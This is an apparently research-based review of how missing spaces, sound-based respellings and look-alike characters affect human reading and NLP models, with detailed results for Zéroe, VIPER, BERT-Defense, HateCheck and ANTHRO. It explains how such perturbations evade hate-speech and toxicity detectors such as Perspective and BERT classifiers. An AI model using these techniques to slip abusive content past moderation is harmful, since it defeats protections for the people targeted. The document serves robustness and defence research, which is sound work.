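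Rayner and Pollatsek (1996) published a reply entitled *Reading unspaced text is not easy*. Their 1998 study with Fischer, *Unspaced text interferes with both word identification and eye movement control*, is one of several to find that readers' eyes land closer to the beginnings of words when the spaces are missing. This could be because readers normally use spaces to aim at the middle of the next word, or because they read more cautiously when the text is difficult.

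Later evidence mostly supports the critics on how much missing spaces slow reading. Veldre, Drieghe and Andrews, in *Spelling ability selectively predicts the magnitude of disruption in unspaced text reading*, summarise the research as showing that reading speed falls by 30 to 50 per cent when spaces are removed or filled with other characters. This is much more than the 11 per cent slowdown that Rayner and colleagues measured in 2006 for swapped inner letters, and comparable to the 36 per cent for swaps at the start of words. But readers vary widely, and some people in the 1994 experiment lost almost no speed.

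Veldre and colleagues investigated what separates these readers from the rest. They tested 109 students at the University of Sydney on reading comprehension, vocabulary and spelling, then tracked their eyes as they read sentences in four formats:

- with normal spaces
- with a digit in place of each space
- without spaces, but with alternate words in capitals
- without spaces or any other sign of where words begin

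On average, unspaced text led to more and longer fixations and, unlike in the 1994 experiment, more backward eye movements. Students with higher reading scores read faster in every format, but missing spaces disrupted them about as much as the other students. Poor spellers, however, had much more trouble with unspaced text than good spellers did. This weakens the analogy with infants, because knowing precisely how words are written helped most.

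Much of the difficulty of reading unspaced text is finding where one word ends and the next begins. Veldre and colleagues cite experiments in which unspaced text became substantially easier to read when alternate words were in bold or in a different colour. Context also helps. *Reading without spaces revisited* compared normal sentences with shuffled versions of the same words. On some measures, including how accurately people identified a word from the sentence, shuffling the words did more harm when the spaces were also missing.

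In *Eye movements of older and younger readers when reading unspaced text*, Rayner, Yang and colleagues found that both age groups took much longer to read text without spaces, and that older readers had far more difficulty than younger ones.

These experiments removed or filled every space, whereas Zéroe usually leaves some in place. One "isdriving" among normal words should therefore slow a reader less than these experiments found, though they did not measure how much less. People also get some practice reading joined words in hashtags, email addresses and web addresses. Segmentation therefore fits Zéroe's rule that people must be able to read the result, if the rule allows slower reading.

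### Separating joined words again

A subword tokeniser can split joined words in the right place by accident. In "isdriving", the letters of "driving" are still together and in order, so byte-pair encoding can merge them into one token. If the result is "is" plus "driving", the model receives both words and loses only the space.

Eger and Benz suggest that this is why segmentation harmed RoBERTa, the improved version of BERT that they tested, relatively little. Its accuracy at judging how two sentences relate fell from 90 to 69 per cent at the high level. They did not test the explanation separately.

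The repair is only partial, for two reasons. The tokeniser merges characters by frequency rather than meaning, so a token can straddle the boundary between two words. RoBERTa's tokeniser also treats a word that follows a space as a different token from the same letters inside a longer string. Even if it splits "isdriving" into "is" and "driving", the model therefore receives a less familiar token for "driving" than usual.

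Correctors that work word by word have a more basic problem. They split the text at its spaces and replace each string with the most likely single word, so they cannot turn "theensuing" into "the ensuing". Keller and colleagues report how correctors handled the sentence "theensuing battls abd airstrikes killed at peast 10 militqnts", which also contains typos. Pyspellchecker, a simple spell-checker based on edit distance and word frequency, left "theensuing" unchanged. The neural corrector built by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton turned it into "tunney".

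BERT-Defense, Keller and colleagues' own method, treats the position of word boundaries as something to be worked out. It handles "isdriving" as follows:

1. Compare the string with every entry in BERT's dictionary of words and word fragments, and find the part of the string that each entry matches with the fewest edits. "Is" matches letters 1 to 2 and "driving" matches letters 3 to 9, both with no edits.
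2. List every way of covering the whole string with such parts, without gaps or overlaps. Each way is a segmentation hypothesis.
3. Find the closest dictionary entry for each part, and add up the edit distances to get the cost of the hypothesis.
4. Combine the hypotheses for all the strings in the sentence, and give combinations with lower total costs a higher probability.

The cost of a hypothesis c with parts 1 to n is therefore

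d(c) = min dist(part 1) + min dist(part 2) + … + min dist(part n),

where "min dist" is the edit distance from a part to its closest matching entry. For three possible cuts of "isdriving", this gives:

| Cut | Closest entries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| is + driving | exact matches for both parts | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| isdriving | no exact match | at least 1 |
| i + s + d + r + i + v + i + n + g | exact matches for all nine letters | 0 |

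The correct split has an edit distance of zero, which is better than the score for leaving the string whole. But splitting the string into nine single letters also gives zero, because BERT's dictionary contains every letter and the formula has no penalty for extra pieces. Edit distance alone cannot separate the two splits, so BERT-Defense relies on later steps, in which BERT revises the words to fit their context and a second language model, GPT, rates how natural each resulting sentence is.

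The method restored the example above as "the ensuing battle and air strikes killed at least 10 militants". The only difference from the original is the space added to "airstrikes", which shows that a plausible split can still fail to match the original.

Keller and colleagues compared the methods on 400 sentences with segmentation at p = 0.3. MoverScore measures similarity in meaning to the original sentence, and higher scores are better. The last column gives the average edit distance remaining after correction.

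| Method | MoverScore | Remaining edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Defense, without knowledge of the perturbation type | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| Pyspellchecker | 0.46 | 4.5 |
| Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton's corrector | 0.40 | 6.2 |

The two word-by-word correctors probably caused some damage themselves. Even if the probabilities restart, segmentation at p = 0.3 removes only about a quarter of the spaces, so a sentence would need about 19 words to lose 4.5 spaces. The longest sentence that Keller and colleagues print in full has 15 words.

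BERT-Defense can separate words when an attacker has deleted the spaces between them, but it can't rejoin a word that an attacker has split by adding a space. It splits the text at the existing spaces, then looks for further cuts inside each string, so none of its hypotheses joins "dri ving" into one word.

### Missing and added spaces in hate speech

Zéroe's intruder perturbation can insert spaces or other symbols, so it does not isolate the effect of added spaces. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests missing and added spaces separately. It uses 3,728 short English texts, sorted into 29 tests, to check whether hate speech detectors classify particular kinds of content correctly. The researchers chose the tests by reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Five of the tests contain hateful texts with altered spelling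 or spacing.

Earlier research had found that both removing and adding spaces worked against a hate speech detector. Röttger and colleagues also point out that joined words resemble hashtags, and one interviewee had seen Islamophobic hashtags circulating.

The table shows the percentage of hateful texts that each of four detectors identified. Two are versions of BERT, each trained on a different collection of tweets and named here after the researchers who compiled it. The other two are commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective (tested in December 2020) and Two Hat's SiftNinja (tested in January 2021).

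| Test | Example | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | – | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | haet | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing characters | cancr | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Missing space | Deathto | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Added spaces | k i l l | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Letters replaced by digits | sh1t | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

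The two BERT models and Perspective handled added spaces worse than missing ones. Their detection rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower on texts with missing spaces than on all hateful texts, and 16 to 32 points lower on texts with added spaces. The comparison is rough because the tests use different sentences. SiftNinja labelled almost everything as harmless, so its scores are little help in judging the effect of spacing.

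Tokenisation is a likely explanation for the BERT results. "Deathto" still contains "death" as an unbroken run of letters, which a tokeniser may recover. The spaces in "k i l l" force the tokeniser to produce four separate letters, none of which carries the meaning of "kill".

HateCheck also provides direct evidence that people understood its texts. Five trained annotators labelled each text as hateful or not. Röttger and colleagues removed every text on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with other texts built from the same templates. Only 22 of the original 3,901 texts failed this check. However, the annotators only had to recognise hate, which is easier than writing out the sentence correctly. The altered texts also usually had just one damaged word or phrase.

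Tests of spacing do not transfer easily to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages and replaces some of the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, which do not use the Latin alphabet. Mandarin needed a replacement for the missing-spaces test because Chinese is normally written without spaces between words.

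## Respelling words by sound

Phonetic respelling, unlike segmentation, changes the letters of a word, ideally without changing its pronunciation, as in "fone" for "phone". Eger and Benz note that English offers many opportunities for this because its spelling is irregular, and that people respell words both by mistake and as wordplay.

Respelling a word by sound can produce another real word, such as "byte" for "bite", or a pseudohomophone, a non-word that sounds like a real word, such as "brane" for "brain". Psychologists have long used pseudohomophones to study whether people use the sounds of words when they read silently. Phonetic respelling therefore has more direct support from reading research than most other perturbations in the catalogue.

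### Reading a word by its sound

A misspelling that keeps the sound of a word usually keeps most of its letters too, so experiments have to separate the two effects. Blythe, Dickins and colleagues (2020) did this in *The role of phonology in lexical access in teenagers* by comparing three spellings of each word: the correct one ("cheese"), a pseudohomophone ("cheeze") and a control that replaces the same letter but changes the sound ("cheene"). They tracked the eye movements of 88 teenagers, some with a history of dyslexia, as they read sentences containing one of these spellings. Younger and older readers, with and without dyslexia, all read the pseudohomophones faster than the controls.

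Skilled adults show the same advantage. *The Changing Role of Phonology in Reading Development* (Milledge and Blythe, 2019) describes an experiment in which "serial killers" became either "cereal killers" or "verbal killers". Readers spent less time on "cereal", which has the right sound, than on "verbal". When the wrong word also looked much like the right one, as "heel" does for "heal", reading times did not differ significantly from those for the correct word. Nonwords that sound like real words, such as "brane", produced a similar pattern. The advantage appeared the first time readers' eyes rested on the word, which suggests that sound helps them identify words rather than coming to mind afterwards.

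Proofreading experiments provide similar evidence. Van Assche, Duyck and Hartsuiker (2013), in *Phonological Recoding in Error Detection*, found that Dutch schoolchildren overlooked "wein", which sounds like "wijn" (wine), more often than "wijg", which does not. Milledge and Blythe report that adults as well as children wrongly accepted sentences such as "Her bloo dress was new" more often than control sentences. Readers who miss the mistake have presumably read the intended word.

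The task in these experiments was easier than in Zéroe. Blythe and colleagues altered one word per sentence and wrote each sentence so that readers could guess that word, as in "Gareth threw the rugby bewl to his friend who caught it". At its high level, Zéroe is meant to respell four words in five, which would leave much less context for guessing.

Whether a respelling keeps the sound also depends on who is reading. Blythe and colleagues used "borl" as a pseudohomophone of "ball", and the two sound the same in much of England but not to most Americans, who would pronounce the "r". Some readers may not use sound at all. *Reading without phonology* measured Spanish readers' brain responses to a word that followed either a pseudohomophone or an ordinary non-word. Early responses differed between the two conditions in hearing readers, but not in skilled deaf readers.

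Even people who use sound don't recognise every pseudohomophone. In *A Common Left Occipito-Temporal Dysfunction in Developmental Dyslexia and Acquired Letter-By-Letter Reading?*, German readers without dyslexia judged whether written non-words sounded like real words, and said yes to 84 per cent of the pseudohomophones. In earlier work, short ones such as "Prot" for "Brot" (bread) had caused more errors than long ones such as "Broduktion" for "Produktion", perhaps because readers pronounced the short ones too carefully. *Speed and accuracy of dyslexic versus typical word recognition* reports no pseudohomophone effect, but it tested whether a pseudohomophone distracted people from a real word, not whether they could understand it in a sentence.

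### From letters to sounds and back

Zéroe generates respellings by converting a word into phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language, and then converting the phonemes back into letters. The procedure has four steps:

1. A neural network turns the letters into phonemes.
2. A second network turns the phonemes back into letters.
3. A third network estimates how similar the old and new spellings sound.
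4. If they sound similar, the new spelling replaces the old one. Otherwise, the word stays as it was.

For example, "attacks" becomes "attaks". Eger and Benz added the similarity filter because the round trip gave some words a very different pronunciation. They do not give the cut-off for "similar". Their printed example, in which "Adversarial" becomes "Advorcariel", suggests that it is loose, since most readers would pronounce the "c" as a "k".

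Eger and Benz trained the first two networks on Combilex, a dictionary of English pronunciations in a standard American accent. They trained the third on pairs of words in four classes of 5,000 pairs each: identical, very similar, similar and different. All the "similar" and "different" pairs came from Combilex, as did 1,300 of the pairs in each of the other two classes. Eger and Benz collected the remaining 3,700 in each from websites listing homophones and internet slang, such as "luv" for "love", and sorted the slang by hand.

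To classify the Combilex pairs, they calculated a similarity from the edit distance between the two words' phonemes:

similarity = 1 − (phoneme edit distance ÷ number of phonemes in the shorter word)

"Cheese" and "cheene" each have three phonemes (ch, ee, z and ch, ee, n). One substitution turns the first into the second, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. "Bite" and "byte" need no edits, so their similarity is 1.

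The published class limits don't fit this formula. Eger and Benz label a pair identical if its similarity is 0, very similar between 0 and 0.1, similar between 0.1 and 0.3, and different above 0.3. Words that sound exactly the same have a similarity of 1, so they would count as different. The limits make sense only for a distance, which is the same formula without "1 −":

| Pair | Phoneme edits | Phonemes in shorter word | Similarity | Class as published | Distance | Class if the limits apply to distance |
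|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bite, byte | 0 | 3 | 1 | different | 0 | identical |
| attack, attach | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | different | 0.25 | similar |
| cheese, cheene | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | different | 0.33 | different |
| cheese, dog | 3 | 3 | 0 | identical | 1 | different |

The mismatch is probably an error in the write-up. If the labels had really been reversed, the homophones that Eger and Benz added to the closest classes would have contradicted the Combilex examples.

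Even with the slip corrected, the classes depend on word length. A pair that differs by one phoneme can count as "very similar" only if the shorter word has at least 11 phonemes, and few English words are that long. This may be why Combilex supplied so few examples for that class. In a word of three phonemes, any change makes the pair "different". The formula also weights all substitutions equally, so replacing "s" with "z" counts as much as replacing it with "g", although "s" and "z" sound much more alike.

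### Why the perturbation came out weak

The phonetic perturbation did the least damage of any in Zéroe, lowering RoBERTa's scores by no more than about 10 percentage points. Eger and Benz think this is because it changed few words. Many respellings were identical to the original word, and the filter discarded others. In their example sentence, "are" and "harmless" are unchanged.

This outcome is likely because the second network was trained on correctly spelled words, so its output for the sounds of a familiar word will often be the normal spelling. A new spelling appears when the network makes an error, and the filter then removes errors that sound too different from the original word. More accurate networks could therefore make the perturbation even weaker.

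An unknown share of the words selected for this perturbation stay the same, so p is a poor measure of how much of the text changed. A model with no information about pronunciation would also score well on text that was mostly unaltered, so the small fall in RoBERTa's scores does not show that RoBERTa can use sound.

Zéroe has no controls like those in the reading experiments. A fairer test would include them and would count only the words that changed. For example, a model that used sound should do better on "cheeze" than on "cheene", though each differs from "cheese" by one letter.

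### A stronger version

Keller and colleagues also judged Zéroe's phonetic perturbation too weak and replaced it when they tested correction methods. Their version looks up a word's pronunciation in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, so it does not need a network to predict the sounds. It then turns the sounds back into letters using statistics on which letters represent each phoneme in English. An alignment program produced these statistics by matching the letters of dictionary words to their phonemes, using a list of word frequencies.

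The new method draws the letters for each phoneme at random instead of always choosing the most likely spelling. The perturbation level p controls how often it draws unusual spellings. At a low p, an "f" sound is nearly always spelled "f", while a higher p makes "ph" or "gh" more likely.

The method turned "A man is driving a car" into "Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar". At p = 0.7, it turned "Two large dogs running in some grass" into "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass". "Izz", "to" and "sum" keep the sound of the original words, but "dreyvinn" and "wronsing", on the most natural reading, do not. The method begins with the right sounds, but a reader may pronounce the chosen letters differently. The "ey" in "dreyvinn" is more likely to remind people of "they" than of "drive". Keller and colleagues call the sentences high-quality, but they describe no final check on pronunciation like Zéroe's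 filter.

The stronger version changes more text. Keller and colleagues applied it at five levels and tested the same three correction methods they had tested on segmentation. The scores below are MoverScores (higher is better). BERT-Defense again received no information about the perturbation type.

| Method | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Defense | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
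| Pyspellchecker | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton's corrector | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

At p = 0.3, BERT-Defense scored about 0.57 on both phonetic text and text with vowels removed, much lower than its 0.83 on keyboard typos. The comparison is rough because p does not control the same thing in each perturbation. Still, phonetic respelling, the least harmful perturbation in Zéroe, became one of the hardest to repair once it altered enough of the text.

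Context helped BERT-Defense restore some sentences. For example, it turned the sentence about the dogs into "two large dogs rolling in the grass", which is fluent and nearly right. But the method compares words by their letters and has no information about how they sound. Keller and colleagues also built a version with rules for look-alike characters, inserted symbols, missing vowels and shuffled letters. These rules raised the score on text with missing vowels from 0.57 to 0.79, but the score on phonetic text only from 0.57 to 0.59. The lack of a rule for sound may help explain why people still restored phonetic text better than BERT-Defense did.

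### Respellings that people write

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) starts from spellings that people have actually written, whereas both generators produce plausible ones without using real examples. Its method, ANTHRO, extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from about 18 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts, Wikipedia discussions and search queries. The researchers chose sources with a lot of abusive or sensitive language because they expected people to disguise words there.

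ANTHRO groups words by a code for their sound. It adapts Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames, which keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels and replaces the remaining consonants with digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Soundex is too coarse because it also gives "bat" and "boot" the same code, so ANTHRO keeps more letters from the start of the word. It also treats look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same letter. To find respellings of "democrats", ANTHRO looks for words that have the same code and are within a small edit distance, and finds "demokRATs".

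The code is only a rough guide to pronunciation, and many of the 600,000 entries are not phonetic respellings in Zéroe's sense. People also repeat letters ("dirrrty"), add hyphens ("de-pres-sion") and replace letters with digits ("mor0ns"). The collection counts spellings that differ only in capitalization as separate entries, and it includes apparent typos such as "demkcrats".

Le and colleagues also checked how many of the spellings produced by different methods appear in real comments. For Reddit, they used five common swear words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. For a collection of 34 million comments on news sites, they used more than 3,000 offensive words. TextBugger and DeepWordBug are earlier attacks that alter characters according to fixed rules.

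| Method | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% |

ANTHRO has an advantage in this comparison because it takes its spellings from human writing. The low figures for the other methods are more informative, since they show how rarely people write the spellings their rules generate. Le and colleagues did not include Zéroe's phonetic perturbation, so the share of its respellings that people use is unknown.

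Crowd workers and professional annotators compared ANTHRO with TextBugger. They saw an original comment with two altered versions, one from each method, and chose which kept the meaning better. In a separate task, they chose which looked more like human writing. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and higher scores favour ANTHRO.

| Question | Crowd workers | Professional annotators |
|---|---|---|
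| Which keeps the meaning better? | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Which is more likely to be by a person? | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Each score is based on only about 50 judgements, but all four differ significantly from 0.5. The annotators' reasons for their choices included sound and intelligibility. For example, they preferred "dummb" to "dub" for "dumb", and "faiilure" to "faioure" for "failure". The results show that people find ANTHRO's spellings easier to read than TextBugger's, but they do not show how easily people can read either.

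When Le and colleagues inserted human respellings at random, the precision of Perspective, the toxicity detector, fell moderately, from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of the words altered and to 0.82 with half altered. It fell to 0.12 under an attack that used prediction scores to select the most damaging alterations from both ANTHRO and TextBugger.

An obvious remedy is to give the model information about how words sound. Le and colleagues trained a small classifier that received only the sound code of each word. Attacks with ANTHRO's spellings succeeded against it in 2 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 71 to 82 per cent against BERT. The test favoured the classifier, however, because it used the same kind of code that ANTHRO uses to find its spellings. When the attack could also use TextBugger's typos, which often change how a word sounds, it succeeded in about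 90 per cent of cases on two of the three datasets.

*PHISH in MESH* (2025) deals with Korean, where respelling by sound makes strings outside a tokeniser's vocabulary more likely. It proposes giving a detector the phonemes along with the text, so that some information about the word remains when the spelling no longer helps.

A year after ANTHRO, *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Yiran and colleagues, 2023) presented a larger collection, a searchable database of more than 2 million written forms in over 400,000 sound groups. The researchers keep updating it from Reddit and Twitter. The total includes correctly spelled words, so the number of respellings is smaller.

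The database also suggests that people sometimes have reasons for respelling words besides hiding them. In Twitter searches from November 2021, 67 per cent of tweets found with "democrats" were negative, but the share rose to 87 per cent when the search included respellings. For "vaccine", it rose from 46 to 61 per cent. Some respellings, such as "democRATs" and "repubLIEcans", express hostility themselves, so they would break the rule that a perturbation must leave the meaning of a text unchanged. A detector that rates a sentence as more hostile after "democrats" becomes "democRATs" may therefore be correct.

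## Look-alike characters

Zéroe's visual perturbation replaces characters with similar-looking ones, such as "ĉ" for "c". The closest substitutes are homoglyphs, which *Data interference* (2025) defines as characters that look the same, or nearly the same, but have different computer codes. Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а", for example, look identical in most fonts.

People use look-alike characters in internet slang and logos, and to disguise spam and abuse. Eger and colleagues built VIPER partly for content moderation, because systems that detect toxic comments regularly receive such text. They also mention people who use look-alikes to protect their privacy or avoid censorship.

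### One shape, two codes

Computers store each character as a number. Unicode, the standard most software uses, gives Latin "a" the number 97 and Cyrillic "а" the number 1072. These numbers don't encode shape, so a model that processes text receives two unrelated characters. It could learn that they are alike only from text that uses them in the same way. Ordinary text rarely does, because Latin "a" appears in English words and Cyrillic "а" in Russian ones.

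A homoglyph also breaks up tokens, much as a typo does, so the model receives "attack" with a Cyrillic "а" in fragments. Using bytes instead of tokens as input doesn't solve the problem, because UTF-8 stores Latin "a" as one byte and Cyrillic "а" as two other bytes.

Eger and colleagues tested what a model learns about the shapes of characters from text alone. They used a version of ELMo, a 2018 language model that builds its representation of each word from the word's characters, and gave it a learned vector for each of 30,000 Unicode characters. After training on a billion words, the vectors contained almost no visual information. The characters with vectors closest to that of "e" included "é", but most of the others were unrelated, and many were Chinese.

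### How readers handle look-alikes

Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, studied "leet", a style of writing that uses digits as letters. As in the experiment with "duvo" and "DIVA", they flashed a string of characters for 50 milliseconds before a normal word and timed how quickly people recognised the word as real. The table shows the results for 24 Spanish students, none of whom knew leet.

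| First string | Example before MATERIAL | Response time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | MATERIAL | 558 ms | 2.9% |
| Similar symbols | M△T€R!△L | 556 ms | 2.7% |
| Similar digits | M4T3R14L | 563 ms | 3.5% |
| Dissimilar symbols | M□T%R?□L | 581 ms | 4.3% |
| Dissimilar digits | M6T2R76L | 599 ms | 6.5% |
| Other letters | MOTURUOL | 607 ms | 6.9% |

Digits and symbols that resembled letters helped about as much as the word itself, and the small differences among these three conditions were not significant. Wrong letters helped least, probably because they suggested other words, whereas a square or a percent sign doesn't suggest any letter. Replacing a letter with a different letter is therefore risky when people are supposed to be able to read the altered text.

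Substituted letters can still help people recognise a word if they look enough like the originals. Fernández-López, Perea and Marcet (2023), in *Breaking the boundaries*, describe earlier experiments in which "obiect" helped people recognise "OBJECT" about as much as "object" did. Even "docurnent", with "rn" in place of "m", worked roughly as well as "document". VIPER and Zéroe replace one character with one other, so neither can replace "m" with "rn".

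This tolerance seems to arise when people identify letters, before they recognise the whole word. In *Priming by NUMB3R5 Does Not Involve Top-Down Feedback*, Kinoshita and Lagoutaris found that look-alike digits helped as much with single letters as with three-letter words. In *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš*, Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch (2023) reached a similar conclusion using accents that don't exist in Spanish. They showed 44 students either a word ("amigo") or a made-up word ("agimo") for 750 milliseconds, then asked which of two letters it had contained. Half of the strings had these accents on about two-thirds of their letters, as in "ãmîgô". The accents lowered accuracy from 96.0 to 94.7 per cent for words and from 93.7 to 92.2 per cent for made-up words, and had no measurable effect on response times. If readers needed to know the word to identify its accented letters, accuracy should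 have dropped more for made-up words, but the drops were similar.

Look-alikes slowed readers down in *Eye movements when reading words with $YMβOL$ and NUM83R5* (2009), an eye-tracking study of people reading whole sentences. Digits slowed them more than symbols, especially at the beginning of a word. Accents also slow people slightly. Duñabeitia and colleagues cite a French experiment in which people took about 11 milliseconds longer to classify "chēval" by meaning than "cheval".

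It may also matter whether a substitute adds something to a letter or leaves something out. Solaja and Perea (2026), in *Are letter features weighted asymmetrically during the early moments of lexical access?*, tested 45 Serbian readers on pairs of Cyrillic letters that differ by one stroke, such as "Л" and "Љ". Readers responded to a word almost as quickly after briefly seeing a version with a missing stroke as after seeing the word itself, with a difference of about 1 millisecond. When the version had an extra stroke, they were about 25 milliseconds slower. Earlier studies had found the same asymmetry with accents. Most of VIPER's accents add a mark, which is the kind of change that slowed readers more, although the Serbian letters stand for different sounds and an invented accent does not.

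### VIPER's three sets of neighbours

VIPER replaces each character in a text with probability p, independently of the others, and chooses the substitute from up to 20 visual neighbours. Eger and colleagues compared three ways of finding these neighbours, all restricted to the first 30,000 Unicode characters.

| Set | How it finds neighbours | A good substitute | A poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
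| Pixel images | similar pictures of the characters | ę for e | b for h |
| Unicode descriptions | official names that mention the same letter and case | à for a | и for i |
| Easy accents | one hand-picked accent per letter | ĉ for c | – |

For the pixel set, the researchers drew each character as an image of 24 by 24 pixels and put the rows end to end, which gives a vector of 24 × 24 = 576 numbers between 0 and 255. They could then compare any two characters by their cosine similarity:

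cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

An invented example shows how "h" can become "b". On a grid five pixels high and three wide, "h" can consist of 9 dark pixels and "b" of the same 9 plus one that closes the bottom. If a dark pixel counts as 1 and a blank one as 0, the similarity is 9 / √(9 × 10), or about 0.95 out of 1. The extra pixel lowers the similarity only slightly, although it changes the letter.

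Comparing pixels in fixed positions can also give two forms of the same letter a low similarity. A raised "ˢ" has the shape of an "s", but most of its dark pixels are elsewhere in the image. The set is also harder to read because it alters digits and punctuation as well as letters. A reader can often work out a damaged word from its context, but seldom a damaged number.

The description set uses Unicode's official names instead. Latin "a" is called LATIN SMALL LETTER A, so its neighbours include LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE ("à"). A neighbour is normally a version of the same letter, but it can look quite different. Cyrillic "и", for example, is a neighbour of "i" because it is called CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER I, although it looks like a mirrored "N".

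The same rule can miss perfect homoglyphs. Cyrillic "р" looks exactly like Latin "p", but its Unicode name is CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER ER, after its sound. On average, the pixel and description sets share only four or five of a character's 20 neighbours.

The easy set has one substitute for each of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, always with a mark above or below. It produces sentences such as "Mř. Ĉôffêê iŝ â přôfêssoř". Its weakness is that a table of 52 entries is enough to reverse it. Eger and colleagues note that they could have chosen an even simpler set of visually identical characters, such as Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a".

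The attacks on models used only the description set and the easy set. The defences relied on the pixel images, so attacking with the same images would have given the defences an unrealistic advantage. People also found the pixel set harder to read than the description set.

### Zéroe's image autoencoder

Eger and Benz wanted a measure of similarity based on the shapes of letters and the arrangement of their parts, as they believe human reading is, rather than on individual pixels. They replaced VIPER's three sets with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. It works as follows:

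1. Draw each of about 65,000 Unicode characters as a greyscale image of 24 by 24 pixels.
2. An encoder compresses the image from 576 numbers to 256.
3. A decoder rebuilds the image from the 256 numbers.
4. A third network, the discriminator, tries to tell real images from rebuilt or invented ones. Training against it pushes the decoder towards realistic characters.
5. After training, the 256 numbers become the character's embedding, the vector used to compare it with other characters.

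Zéroe then replaces a letter with one of its 20 nearest neighbours among these embeddings. Compression should help because 256 numbers can't store every pixel separately, so the encoder has to rely on regularities such as strokes and curves.

Eger and Benz judge the embeddings by how well the decoder rebuilds the images and by a plot in which similar-looking characters form clusters. Both checks are reasonable, but good reconstruction shows only that the embeddings preserve the images, not that the distances between embeddings match how similar the characters look to readers. An autoencoder could still place "h" close to "b", and Eger and Benz don't report testing the new neighbours with human readers.

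The larger range of characters includes more substitutes, such as the full-width letters used in East Asian typesetting, whose codes are above 65,000. It still excludes most of the mathematical alphabets that people use for decorative text online, because their codes are even higher.

Results from the two tools are hard to compare because p has a different meaning in each. VIPER changes a share p of all characters, while Zéroe's two settings together change only a share p² of the letters. The table does not account for the small shortfall caused by Zéroe's stopping rule.

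| p | Letters changed by VIPER | Letters changed by Zéroe | Five-letter words left intact by VIPER | Five-letter words left intact by Zéroe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 3% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 0.03% | 20% |

The last two columns matter more for a model that depends on whole words. VIPER spreads its changes over the whole text, so at p = 0.5 it leaves almost no five-letter word intact. Zéroe concentrates its changes in about half of the words, so the model still has correctly spelled context.

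### What VIPER did to the models of 2019

Eger and colleagues tested four tasks:

- letter-to-sound conversion, which turns a word's spelling into its pronunciation
- part-of-speech tagging
- chunking, which groups words into phrases such as noun phrases
- toxic-comment classification

Most of the models built on ELMo or similar technology and are now of historical interest. With the description set, the relative scores were as follows:

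| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Letter-to-sound conversion | about 40% below the clean score at p = 0.1 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | below 60% of the clean score at p = 0.4, for all three taggers |
| Chunking | a steeper fall than tagging |
| Toxic-comment classification | 30% below the clean score only at p = 0.9 |

The largest drop in any experiment was 82 per cent, in chunking. Eger and colleagues suggest that performance falls most on character-level tasks and least on sentence-level tasks. A changed letter in letter-to-sound conversion is like a damaged word in tagging, because the model has to produce an output for each letter in the first task and each word in the second.

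The taggers' results also look less surprising when the changes are counted by word instead of by letter. When each letter has a 40 per cent chance of being changed (p = 0.4), about 92 per cent of five-letter words contain at least one changed letter (1 − 0.6⁵), so the taggers had few intact words to rely on.

The researchers acknowledge that the ranking of the tasks depends partly on how each task is scored. Letter-to-sound conversion is scored by edit distance, where lower is better, so they used its inverse. A relative score of 0.6 therefore means the distance from the correct pronunciation rose by two-thirds (1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67).

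Toxic-comment classification uses AUCROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, so the relative score can't fall much below one half unless the model does worse than guessing. A 30 per cent fall takes the model at least 60 per cent of the way from its clean score to guessing, so the classifier was less robust than the comparison suggests.

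Small amounts of noise also affected moderation, mostly by making the model miss abuse. At p = 0.1, the description set lowered the model's toxicity rating for 24.1 per cent of toxic comments and raised it for 3.2 per cent of harmless ones.

The clearest difference between models and people is that people found the easy accents much easier to read than the description set, while the models' scores fell by almost the same amount under both attacks. For a model without visual information, "â" is no more similar to "a" than a badly chosen substitute is.

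### Teaching a model what characters look like

If the problem is a lack of visual information, supplying it may help. Eger and colleagues replaced ELMo's learned character vectors with the 576-number pixel vectors and retrained it. They call the new version VELMo and the original SELMo.

To see whether the pictures helped, they took clean sentences and checked how often each was closer to its own perturbed version than to an unrelated clean sentence. The results for the description set were:

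| p | VELMo, with pixel vectors | SELMo, with learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 38% |
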